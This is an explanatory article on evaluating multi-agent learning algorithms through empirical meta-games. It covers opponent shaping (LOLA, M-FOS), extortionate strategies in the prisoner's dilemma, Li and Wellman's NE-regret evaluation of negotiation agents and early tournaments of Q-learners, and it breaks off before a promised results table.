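# Empirical meta-games over learning algorithms as an evaluation tool

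## What does it mean to treat learning algorithms as strategies in a game?

An empirical meta-game over learning algorithms is a method for comparing programs that learn. Two learning algorithms play a simple game against each other, both adapting as they play, and the experimenter records each one's payoff. Repeating this for every pair produces a table of payoffs, which defines a new game whose strategies are the learning algorithms themselves. The meta-game is called "empirical" because its payoffs come from simulation, since for most pairs of learners nobody can work them out on paper. Much of the research belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment containing other such programs.

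Game theory usually treats policies as the strategies, one level below learning algorithms. In a repeated game, the same players play one base game many times and can base their actions on what happened earlier. A policy maps what a player has seen to a probability for each action. A learning rule (or learning algorithm, or learner) is a procedure that changes the policy in response to experience. A player who chooses a learning rule instead of a policy commits only to how their play will change, and must accept whatever play results.

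*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the idea of algorithms as strategies. In its model, an algorithm is a sequence of functions, one per round, each of which takes everything the player has observed so far and returns a strategy for the next round. Each player chooses one algorithm at the start, and their payoff is their expected average utility over all T rounds, studied as T grows without limit. A policy that never changes also counts as an algorithm.

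In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), for example, two firms leave their prices to learning algorithms. Each firm makes only one choice, its algorithm's learning rate, which governs how fast the algorithm adapts. The firm's payoff is its discounted profit along the whole learning path, r∫e^(−rt)u(t)dt, where u(t) is its profit at time t and r is the discount rate. The algorithms converge to the competitive equilibrium whatever the two learning rates are, but the choice still matters because the firms earn profits along the way and prices may start high.

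### The base games

Most of the tables are based on a few small games. The payoffs below are those used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022). *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the learning rule LOLA, uses the same payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

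| Base game | Moves (first, second) | Both first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate, defect | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| Matching pennies | heads, tails | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Chicken | swerve, straight | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Matching pennies is zero-sum. One player wins when the coins match and the other when they differ, so the two roles are not interchangeable. In chicken, a player whose opponent swerves does slightly better by driving straight than by swerving, but if both drive straight, each loses 100.

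The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed in 2017, extends the same kind of dilemma over time. A red and a blue player move around a small grid (3 by 3 in Lu and colleagues' version) on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players pick up every coin they can, half of the coins take 2 points from the other player, and each player's expected total is zero. If they leave each other's coins alone, both score above zero. A policy for this game has to control movement around the grid, so representing it requires a neural network.

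For the three matrix games a policy is much smaller. Foerster and colleagues let each player remember only the previous round, so a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two such policies form a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on the current one), so both players' expected returns can be calculated by algebra, without simulating any rounds. The return is a discounted sum of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payoff one round later counts 0.96 times as much. Multiplying the sum by 1 − 0.96 converts it to a per-round figure, which is −1 for permanent mutual cooperation and −2 for permanent mutual defection.

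Restricting strategies to one round of memory is less limiting than it sounds. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that against a player with a fixed one-round memory strategy, any longer-memory strategy yields exactly the same scores as some one-round strategy. They drop the opening move and work with four probabilities instead of five, because their scores are long-run averages. The theorem depends on the one-round player's strategy being fixed. A player whose five probabilities change after every episode is in effect using a far longer memory, and Foerster and colleagues accordingly describe learning agents as equivalent to policies with unbounded memory.

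### Equilibrium, tit-for-tat and extortion

A strategy is a best response to an opponent's strategy if no alternative earns more against it. One strategy dominates another if it earns at least as much against every possible opponent and more against at least one. It strictly dominates if it earns more against every opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by switching alone.

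In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, since it yields 0 rather than −1 if the other player cooperates and −2 rather than −3 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Matching pennies also has one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. Chicken has two equilibria without randomisation, each with one player going straight and the other swerving, and each player prefers the one in which they go straight. If the prisoner's dilemma is repeated for an unlimited number of rounds and the players are patient enough, it has infinitely many equilibria, by a classical result called the folk theorem. These include both players always defecting and both playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. As a memory-one policy, tit-for-tat cooperates with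 probability 1 in the first round and after any round in which the opponent cooperated, and with probability 0 otherwise.

Press and Dyson's discovery was a less friendly family of policies. A zero-determinant strategy is a memory-one policy whose probabilities satisfy a condition that forces a straight-line relation between the two players' average scores, no matter how the other side plays. (The condition makes a certain determinant vanish, hence the name.) Extortion is the variety that fixes the relation at

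s₁ − P = χ (s₂ − P),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the extortioner and the partner, P is the payoff of mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Whatever the partner gains over mutual defection, the extortioner gains χ times as much. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, χ = 1.

Applied to the payoffs in the table with χ = 3, their formulas give, for example, an extortionate policy that cooperates with probability 6/7 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being the only one to cooperate, 5/14 after being the only one to defect, and never after mutual defection. A partner who always cooperates in response averages about −1.57 a round, while the extortioner averages about −0.71. The partner does worse than the −1 of mutual cooperation, but full cooperation is still the best response because defecting against this policy leads to −2. A player can always secure −2 by defecting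 in every round, and extortion never drives a partner below that level, so an average under −2 needs some other explanation, as Lu and colleagues point out. Two extortioners also do worse against each other than two players of tit-for-tat, as Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) note in *Meta-Value Learning*.

### Four learning rules

None of these policies specifies how a player might come to adopt it. In the experiments on matrix games, players learn between episodes, when both may change their policies. An episode is one complete play of the repeated game under the current pair of policies. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two policies' parameters, V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) the returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.

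The naive learner (NL) takes a small step uphill on its own return:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

with step size δ. The gradient gives the effect of changing θ₁ while θ₂ stays put. This is ordinary gradient ascent, and when only one thing is learning it works well. With two learners the formula is slightly wrong at every step, because θ₂ moves as well. In the prisoner's dilemma the error is expensive. Unless the partner's policy already rewards cooperation strongly enough, the gradient favours defection for both players, and each step towards defection removes some of the other's reason to cooperate.

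LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, replaces the objective. Instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), the LOLA learner climbs

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

This is player 1's return after player 2 has taken one naive step of size η. For a small step, a first-order approximation turns the objective into V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, treating the factor ∇₂V₁ as a constant, and arrive at the update

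θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first two terms are the same as in naive learning. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 would gain if player 2's policy moved in each direction, and the second derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in player 1's policy would change the gradient that player 2 is about to follow. Their product pushes θ₁ towards policies that make player 2's next step benefit player 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, that can mean returning cooperation for cooperation, which gives player 2 an incentive to learn to cooperate. Earlier work by Zhang and Lesser also predicted the opponent's next step, but only to respond to it. Researchers now call deliberately influencing that step "opponent shaping".

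The exact LOLA update uses the opponent's parameters and return function, and it assumes that the opponent learns naively. Foerster and colleagues relax the first requirement with a version that estimates the opponent's parameters, θ₂, from observed moves, but this version still assumes naive learning, which is false whenever two LOLA learners meet. Cooijmans and colleagues identify a second inconsistency, that LOLA extrapolates the opponent's learning while holding the learner's own policy fixed. Higher-order versions, which assume a LOLA opponent and so on upwards, only move the mismatch between the assumed and actual opponent to another level.

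Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) drops the derivatives through the opponent's update. Lu and colleagues instead train a "meta-policy", a function that takes the current situation between two learners and outputs the policy player 1 should play next. Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop starts with random policies for both players. After each episode, the opponent updates by whatever learning rule it uses, and the meta-policy picks player 1's next policy. In the matrix games, this continues for 100 updates. The outer loop then adjusts the meta-policy to increase player 1's total return over the whole inner loop, and starts again from new random policies.

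The meta-game can be treated as a reinforcement learning problem in which each step is a whole episode of the base game. The state is the pair of policies, the action is the next policy, and the reward is the episode's return. Any general-purpose optimiser can then be applied to it. Lu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates many candidate meta-policies and keeps the best. In the matrix games, the meta-policy is a small neural network that takes both players' probabilities as input and outputs new ones. In the Coin Game, it takes the record of the last episode as input, without access to the opponent's parameters, and passes a vector to a second network, which plays the game. To train M-FOS against itself, Lu and colleagues began with naive learners as partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents, because starting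 with two M-FOS agents gave unstable results that depended heavily on the initial policies.

Since the reward covers a hundred updates, a meta-policy can accept early losses in order to influence the opponent's later policy, whereas LOLA looks one update ahead. It is debatable whether M-FOS is a learning rule at all. Cooijmans and colleagues remark that it learns to act with learning awareness rather than to learn with it, because a trained meta-policy may jump from one policy to a quite different one without the gradual improvement that people associate with learning. M-FOS does qualify under the broad definition used above, which includes any procedure that changes a policy from experience. But its results in a table of learners also reflect a long period of training before the match, which the naive learner does not have.

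Lu and colleagues also built a baseline, M-MAML, which optimises only a player's initial policy to maximise the summed return over all later updates. The player then learns naively from that policy, and the method assumes that the opponent also learns naively.

### Two things called "the meta-game"

Lu and colleagues use "meta-game" for the decision problem on which M-FOS trains, but the word also commonly refers to the table of learners. In the table, a strategy is an entire learning rule, each side chooses once, and a payoff summarises a whole run of learning. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the term this way. Its strategies pair a pretrained pricing policy with a learning rate for the test period, and it looks for equilibria among those pairs. In M-FOS's training problem, the agent instead chooses a policy, and chooses again after every episode.

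The sequential problem is related to the table roughly as chess, played move by move, is related to a crosstable of results between chess engines. Cooijmans and colleagues describe naive learning and LOLA as fixed meta-policies inside the sequential problem, each a rule for getting from the current pair of policies to the next. The average return from running two such rules against each other is one cell of the table. It seems best to reserve "meta-game" for the table and to call M-FOS's training problem just that.

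When the strategies are learning rules, an equilibrium requires that no player gain by switching to another rule. Much of the older literature on learning did not test this. According to *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012), most research had looked for learning procedures that reach an equilibrium of the base game if all players adopt them, but in most cases a player could do better in some games by using a different procedure. Brafman and Tennenholtz had proposed a stricter standard, the learning equilibrium, in which no player gains by abandoning the prescribed learning rule in any game of a given class.

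Popular algorithms can fall far short of that standard. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithm's rationality ratio as the highest payoff a player can get by deviating from it, divided by the payoff from following it. This ratio has no constant upper bound across all games for fictitious play, which best-responds to how often the opponent has played each action, or for regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past. The paper also constructs two algorithms that reach the ideal ratio of 1 under mild assumptions, so learning algorithms need not fail in this way. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) gives another example, in which one player exploits the others by switching from the algorithm they all follow to one that pursues its own utility. A proof that identical learners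 converge doesn't show whether one of them could gain by switching, because it assumes they all keep following the same algorithm.

### Why an opponent that learns is a different test

A common way to test an agent is to play it against a frozen opponent, one whose policy no longer changes. The opponent may react to the last round, but it always reacts in the same way, so finding a best response is an ordinary optimisation problem. If the opponent learns, the agent's current play also affects which policy the opponent will use later, so it can be sensible for the agent to lose on purpose for a while.

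A policy can score very differently against a learning opponent than against a fixed one, as extortion shows. Press and Dyson paired a player using a fixed extortionate policy (χ = 5) with a partner who repeatedly took small steps to improve his own score. Under the conventional payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives 1. In all ten runs they plot, the partner moved to full cooperation, and the scores settled at 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. Against a fixed opponent that always defects, the same policy scores 1 in the long run, no better than plain defection. Press and Dyson had no proof that a learning partner always gives in, though he did in every run they tried. They add that a partner who understood that the extortioner might relent could refuse to cooperate and hold out for better terms. A naive learner cannot do this because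 its gradient treats the extortioner's policy as fixed, and against a fixed extortioner, refusing to cooperate only lowers its score.

An extortioner need not adapt at all. In what Cooijmans and colleagues call dynamical exploitation, a player instead gains by changing its policy to stay ahead of the other's updates. Extortion is impossible in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, so steady winnings there against an opponent who keeps adapting have to come from the dynamics. The optimal Stackelberg strategy is the mixed strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when the opponent best-responds to it. Committing to this fixed strategy is the best a player can do against some classes of learner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that it need not be the best against others, including the widely used algorithm EXP3, and that a policy that changes over time may achieve a higher payoff.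 M-FOS uses such changing policies to exploit naive learners.

Freezing the learner under test and examining only its final policy also loses information. In the pricing model, every pair of learning rates leads to the same competitive equilibrium, so inspecting the finished algorithms would give no reason to prefer a fast learner to a slow one, even though the firms using them may have earned quite different profits.

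When both sides learn, the score can't be attributed to one algorithm alone, because it also depends on the partner's learning rule, both step sizes, both starting policies and the number of updates the experimenter allowed.

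## How is a payoff table over learning algorithms built?

Lu and colleagues' tables for the matrix games show the procedure well because these games are small enough to calculate every return exactly.

### Filling a cell

The experimenter first chooses the learners and their hyperparameters, the settings that the learner does not change. Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS, naive learning, LOLA and M-MAML, with a learning rate of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and 0.1 in matching pennies. Each row of a table represents a learning rule with particular settings, since the same rule with a lower learning rate may do better or worse against the same opponent.

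*Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this problem. A no-regret algorithm does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets a stricter standard, under which the player would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In simulations on random games, the two kinds of algorithm consistently earned different payoffs against a no-regret opponent. But their learning rates also differed, at 0.2 for the no-regret algorithm and 0.79 for the no-swap-regret algorithm, an adjustment meant to make the comparison fair. The paper leaves open whether the payoffs differed because the algorithms reached different equilibria or only because the learning rates were poorly adjusted.

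To set a starting policy, Lu and colleagues draw a number x from a standard normal distribution for each of the policy's probabilities and convert it with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). About two thirds of these probabilities lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so few starting policies strongly favor either move. M-MAML is an exception because it learns its own starting policy, which can be a large advantage. In chicken, M-FOS averaged −0.94 against LOLA from random starts, but 0.5 when it also learned a starting policy.

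The two learners then play and update 100 times. After each update, the experimenter calculates both players' returns under their current policies. The entry for learner i against learner j is

U(i, j) = the average over runs of (1/T) Σₜ V₁(θ₁ᵗ, θ₂ᵗ),

where i controls θ₁, j controls θ₂, t counts the updates and T is 100. Because the starting policies are random, one match is not enough. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with 4,096 games in parallel.

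In a symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma, each pairing of two different learners fills two cells. For example, when a naive learner played LOLA, the naive learner averaged −1.52, which goes in its row, in LOLA's column. LOLA averaged −1.30, which goes in LOLA's row, in the naive learner's column. Each learner also plays a copy of itself, and these scores fill the diagonal. A table of M learners therefore needs M(M + 1)/2 pairings, or ten for four learners.

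The M-FOS row differs slightly from the others because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each opponent. They used both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and their main table gives the better result for each opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the entry against the naive learner comes from PPO and the entry against LOLA comes from the genetic algorithm, which averaged −0.73 compared with −1.03 for PPO. The row therefore describes a player that knows which learner it will face and can practise against it beforehand. One can treat this as a strategy, but it is much more demanding than naive learning, which uses the same rule against every opponent.

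### What the number measures

Averaging returns over all the updates includes what a learner earns while it is still learning. The alternative is to measure returns only at the end. If a learner earns −2 for the first 20 updates and −1 for the remaining 80, its average return is −1.2 but its final return is −1. The average is the better measure if the learner will be used from the start, since its user will bear the early losses. The final return makes more sense when the learner is trained beforehand and only the finished policy is used.

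Using the final return also assumes that learning has converged. If the policies keep cycling, the result depends on where in the cycle the experimenter stopped. Foerster and colleagues measured returns at the end of 50 training runs. In matching pennies, a pair of naive learners and a pair of LOLA learners both averaged 0, so a table of averages would give them the same entry. But the standard deviation was 0.37 for the naive learners, which had failed to converge, and 0.02 for the LOLA learners, nearly all of which had reached the equilibrium of tossing fair coins.

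The horizon, the number of updates in a match, matters for similar reasons. A learner that accepts early losses to influence its opponent needs enough time afterwards to recover them, so a short match puts it at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues allowed 100 updates in the matrix games but only 16 in the Coin Game, where each episode lasted 16 steps. The effect of the horizon also depends on the learning rate, since a hundred small steps may change a policy no more than ten large ones.

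Another choice is whether to calculate gradients exactly or estimate them from play. Exact gradients require a formula for the return, which exists for the matrix games but not for the Coin Game. Without one, the learners estimate the gradient from batches of episodes, which adds noise. When Foerster and colleagues tried both methods in the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners playing each other ended at −1.98 either way. LOLA learners playing each other ended at −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with estimated ones. LOLA is probably more sensitive to the noise because it also has to estimate a second derivative.

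Games with different roles need more than one table, or a way of combining the roles. In matching pennies, for example, a learner might do better in one role than the other. A single entry per pair, as Lu and colleagues report, cannot show this. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate payoff table for each role. The experimenter can also assign roles at random and average the results, which makes the meta-game symmetric even if the base game is not. A symmetric meta-game is simpler to analyse, but averaging treats skill in the two roles as equally important and hides any difference in how well a learner plays each one.

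### Learning during the match or before it

The tables described so far are co-learning tables, in which both sides keep learning during the match. The other common design is to train each algorithm separately, freeze the policies it produces, and then play the frozen policies against each other. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) develops the most complete version of this design. Both designs produce a table with an algorithm's name on every row and column, but the entries in a co-learning table measure how the algorithms perform while learning against each other, whereas the entries in the second kind measure how their already trained policies perform.

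A co-learning table can show one learner influencing another's learning. If LOLA makes cooperation more attractive to a naive learner, the effect appears in both payoffs. Frozen policies may react to each other's moves, but the way they react stays fixed throughout the match, so pairing them cannot show an extortioner gradually leading a partner to cooperate.

Training separately is better for finding out whether an algorithm's policies work with partners they did not train with. Two copies of an algorithm that train together can settle on a convention, such as who makes the first concession in a negotiation. Another run of the same algorithm, with a different random seed, may settle on a different one. Li and Wellman's design pairs policies from different runs, so a clash of conventions lowers the score. In a co-learning table, the partners can adapt to each other throughout the match, so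 a high score is no evidence that either could work with a new partner.

Separate training also requires fewer runs. Training seventeen learners separately ten times each takes 170 runs, while training every pair together ten times, including each learner with a copy of itself, takes 1,530. The difference is considerable for neural networks, and may be one reason the co-learning tables of Lu and colleagues have only four rows.

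Some experiments combine the two designs. The pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* train beforehand and keep adapting during the match, and M-FOS works in much the same way.

### Where the method comes from

Both designs belong to empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), which estimates a game's payoffs by simulation and then analyses the estimated game. The analyst chooses some strategies, simulates combinations of them, estimates the payoffs and looks for equilibria, then uses the results to choose new strategies or combinations to simulate, and repeats the process. Tuyls and colleagues proved a bound on how much payoff errors can affect the equilibria. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the idea of a game restricted to a limited set of strategies to Armantier and colleagues in 2000. The earliest published example they could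 find of a game estimated by simulation is William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, on bidding in supply chains. Walsh and a group at IBM then studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and a research programme at the University of Michigan developed and named the method. In 2008 Kiekintveld and Wellman applied it to procedures that take a description of a game and return a strategy for it, which they called meta-strategies. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applies the same idea to large language models, treating each model as a meta-strategy that turns a prompt describing a negotiation into a way of negotiating.

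### Li and Wellman's procedure

Li and Wellman treat a training algorithm as a function,

π = 𝓜(G, Θ, ω),

where G is the base game, Θ the algorithm's hyperparameters and ω a random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in training. The output π contains a policy for every role in the game. With G and Θ fixed, the seed is the only source of variation in what the algorithm produces. Li and Wellman acknowledge that the line between a new algorithm and a new setting of an old one is a matter of choice, and an experimenter who cares about a particular hyperparameter can simply enter each setting as a separate algorithm.

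The usual way to deal with random seeds is to run an algorithm several times and average its scores. That works for an agent on its own, but here a policy's score also depends on which seeds produced its opponents. Li and Wellman therefore resample the seeds of all the algorithms together and analyse a new game each time:

1. Train every algorithm with several different seeds and keep all the resulting policies.
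2. For each algorithm, draw as many seeds as it has, with replacement. Some seeds will come up more than once and others not at all. The algorithm's strategy in this round is to pick one of the drawn policies at random.
3. Estimate the payoff table for these strategies, assigning roles at random if the base game has different roles.
4. Calculate whatever statistics are of interest from the table, such as a score for each algorithm or the game's equilibria.
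5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and report how the statistics are distributed.

This is the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating uncertainty by resampling existing data. With ten seeds per algorithm, each draw contains between six and seven distinct seeds on average. If an algorithm's high score depends on one lucky seed, its score will fall whenever that seed is missing, and the final distribution will be wide.

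Repeated resampling takes little compute because the policies never change. Once the experimenter has measured the payoff for every pair of policies, each new table only requires averaging the stored payoffs. But even a million resamples of ten seeds add no information about training beyond what those ten seeds provide.

### Scoring a learner from the table

Once there is a table, the simplest way to score a learner is to average its row. Let u(i, j) be the payoff to learner i against learner j in a symmetric meta-game with M learners. The uniform score is

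uniform(i) = (1/M) Σⱼ u(i, j).

A learner's average score is its expected payoff against an opponent drawn at random from the table. Li and Wellman describe an average over the other algorithms, which would leave out the learner's payoff against itself. A drawback of averaging is that the score depends on which other learners are in the table. Adding several weak learners favors the learners that are best at beating them, even if nobody would choose to use the weak ones.

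Regret compares a learner with the best available alternative. If the opponent picks a learner according to the probabilities σ, then learner i earns u(i, σ) = Σⱼ σ(j) u(i, j) on average, and its regret is

regret(i, σ) = maxₖ u(k, σ) − u(i, σ).

A regret of zero means that no other learner in the table would have done better against σ. A symmetric Nash equilibrium of the meta-game is a mixture σ* that has zero regret when both players use it.

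NE-regret, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2007, is a learner's regret when the opponent plays an equilibrium:

NE-regret(i) = regret(i, σ*) = maxₖ u(k, σ*) − u(i, σ*).

Lower is better. The following invented table shows how the two scores can disagree. Each entry is the payoff to the row learner.

| | against A | against B | against C | Uniform score | NE-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
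| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.33 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 3 |

B has the highest uniform score, but only because it does well against C. C earns nothing against any learner, so a sensible player would never choose it, and with C removed, A is always better than B. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose A. Against A, B earns 2 and A earns 3, so B's NE-regret is 1.

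Using NE-regret means assuming that opponents are rational enough to play an equilibrium. Li and Wellman accept that if there is reason to expect opponents with particular flaws, regret should be measured against those opponents. A bigger practical difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria, and a learner's NE-regret can depend on which one is used. Suppose two learners each earn 1 against a copy of themselves and 0 against each other. Both players choosing the first learner is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. The second learner's NE-regret is 1 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second.

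Balduzzi and colleagues suggested in 2018 that one should use the equilibrium with the highest entropy,

H(σ) = −Σₖ σ(k) log σ(k),

which is larger the more evenly σ spreads its probability. In the example, this is the equilibrium in which each player chooses either learner with probability ½, and both learners then have an NE-regret of zero. The argument for it is that a varied mixture of opponents tests whether a learner can cope with many kinds of rational play. It is still a convention. In this example it picks out the equilibrium with the lowest payoff, an average of ½ instead of 1, and two players who could agree on a learner would not end up there.

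Finding this equilibrium is hard in general, but feasible for a table of modest size. Li and Wellman give each learner k a switch bₖ that is either 0 or 1, and impose the constraints

u* ≥ u(k, σ), u* − u(k, σ) ≤ U bₖ, σ(k) ≤ 1 − bₖ,

where u* is the equilibrium payoff and U is the largest difference between any two payoffs in the table. If bₖ is 0, the first two constraints force learner k to earn exactly u*, so it is a best response. If bₖ is 1, the third constraint sets its probability to zero. Any σ that satisfies all the constraints is therefore an equilibrium, and a standard optimisation program can search among them for the highest entropy. To make the search faster, Li and Wellman approximate the entropy curve with straight segments and accept a solution within 0.05 of the maximum.

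### Seventeen algorithms in a negotiation

Li and Wellman tested their method on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two players divide a pool containing three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, and the whole pool is always worth 10 to each player. The players take turns proposing a division until one accepts. If they never agree, both get nothing.

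The experiment used two versions of the game. In the first, the players have ten rounds and no penalty for delay, so the game resembles an ultimatum, where one side can hold out and leave the other to accept whatever it can get. In the second, they have up to 30 rounds, but the negotiation collapses with probability 0.125 in every round and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 6.5%, which gives the players good reason to agree early.

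Fourteen of the seventeen algorithms learn, and they fall into three broad groups:

- Self-play methods train against their own current or past policies. They include two versions of PPO, called IDPPO and MAPPO, and R-NaD, which became known for playing the board game Stratego at a human level.
- Population methods train against a collection of policies. PSRO repeatedly adds a best response to the equilibrium of the policies it has found so far, while FCP trains a best response to partners of varying skill.
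- Search methods look ahead through possible continuations of the game before each move. G-Search uses a search procedure that Li and Wellman designed for games with hidden information, and VA-Search uses one modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. Li and Wellman also added their search to policies that other algorithms had trained, which gives combinations such as G-Search-R-NaD.

The remaining three are fixed rules. Tough never accepts an offer and always proposes a division that is best for itself, Soft accepts everything, and the third moves at random.

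Each algorithm had ten seeds. Li and Wellman estimated the payoff for each pair of policies from 20,000 simulated games, then analysed a million resampled meta-games for each version of the negotiation. The table gives the mean results for ten of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | NE-regret, no cost of delay | Uniform score, no cost of delay | NE-regret, costly delay | Uniform score, costly delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
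| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.002 | 6.158 | 0.000 | 6.147 |
| G-Search | 0.010 | 6.215 | 0.005 | 6.078 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.977 | 0.045 | 6.121 |
| VA-Search | 0.092 | 6.074 | 0.075 | 6.058 |
| G-Search-IDPPO | 0.480 | 6.088 | 0.450 | 5.820 |
| IDPPO | 0.766 | 5.645 | 0.749 | 5.504 |
| FCP | 1.116 | 5.804 | 0.360 | 5.864 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.017 | 4.542 | 2.685 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.773 | 1.918 | 4.352 |
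| Random moves | 4.274 | 2.391 | 4.161 | 2.370 |

The same four algorithms have the lowest NE-regret in both versions, in the same order, but the order of the top two is uncertain. Without a penalty for delay, the 95% intervals for G-Search-R-NaD (0.002 ± 0.020) and G-Search (0.010 ± 0.046) overlap. The gap between these two and IDPPO is far larger than the uncertainty.

The two scores give broadly similar rankings, but some algorithms rank differently. G-Search-IDPPO has the third-highest uniform score when there is no penalty for delay, but only the eighth-lowest NE-regret. When delay is penalized, Tough has a higher uniform score than random moves but does worse than random moves against opponents who play the equilibrium. Tough is the best response to Soft, so part of its uniform score probably comes from taking nearly everything from Soft, which never refuses. Li and Wellman conclude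 that success against weak strategies can distort the uniform score, and that NE-regret better identifies robust algorithms.

They also calculated a bargaining score, u(i, σ*) × u(σ*, i), to check whether an algorithm does well at the other side's expense. Multiplying the two players' payoffs rewards deals that are good for both. G-Search-R-NaD scored about 44 in each version. Tough scored 6.6 when delay had no penalty and 2.3 when it did, far below even Soft, which scored 27 and 36.

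Adding search during play lowered the mean NE-regret in all ten comparisons, five in each version of the game. Some of the reductions were large. For example, G-Search's NE-regret rose from 0.010 to 0.575 when Li and Wellman removed the search and used only its trained policy. These results come from a single family of games. Li and Wellman had also tuned the learning rates to bring each algorithm's policies close to an equilibrium of the negotiation, so an algorithm might rank differently with other settings.

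A score for each row doesn't show which algorithms beat which others. Li and Wellman therefore drew an arrow from each algorithm to its best response, the algorithm that earned the most against it, and counted how often each arrow appeared in the resampled games. R-NaD's arrow often led to G-Search-R-NaD, which suggests that adding search to a policy is a good way to beat it. IDPPO and MAPPO were often their own best responses, which fits earlier evidence that algorithms trained by self-play adapt too closely to their own play. But G-Search-R-NaD was often its own best response too, and it had the lowest NE-regret, so an algorithm can do well against a copy of itself without doing badly against others.

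## What did tournaments of learning algorithms find before opponent shaping?

Researchers were pitting learning algorithms against each other long before Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round robin. Most of these experiments included Q-learning, an algorithm designed for a single learner in an environment that doesn't change. In a repeated game, its simplest version keeps one number for each action, Q(a), an estimate of what the action is worth. After playing a and receiving payoff r, it sets

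Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′)),

where α is the learning rate and γ is the weight given to future payoffs. It usually plays the action with the highest Q, and occasionally a random one in case its estimates are wrong. Like the naive learner, it treats the other player as part of the environment.

### Leading a Q-learner

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) described Q-learners as followers because they adapt to whatever the other player does. It then introduced two "leader" strategies that don't learn but take advantage of this adaptation.

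The first, Bully, works out the follower's best response to each of its own actions, and then always plays the action that pays Bully most after that response:

i* = argmaxᵢ M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = argmaxⱼ M₂(i, j).

M₁ and M₂ are the payoffs of the leader and the follower. The second leader, Godfather, picks a pair of actions, one for each player, that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. It plays its own action from the pair if the follower played the other one in the previous round. Otherwise it plays a strategy that limits the follower to the guaranteed minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

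Littman and Stone paired the leaders with two Q-learners, Q0, which has no memory, and Q1, which remembers its own last move. They ran each match 100 times, for 30,000 rounds each time, and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator got 0. In chicken, the lone defector got 3.5 and the lone cooperator 1.5, so a crash (mutual defection) was far less harmful than in Lu and colleagues' version. In the assurance game, where players mainly want to match each other, the lone defector got 2 and the lone cooperator 0. In a fourth game, cooperating was always better, and every pair cooperated. The table gives the average payoff of the player named first.

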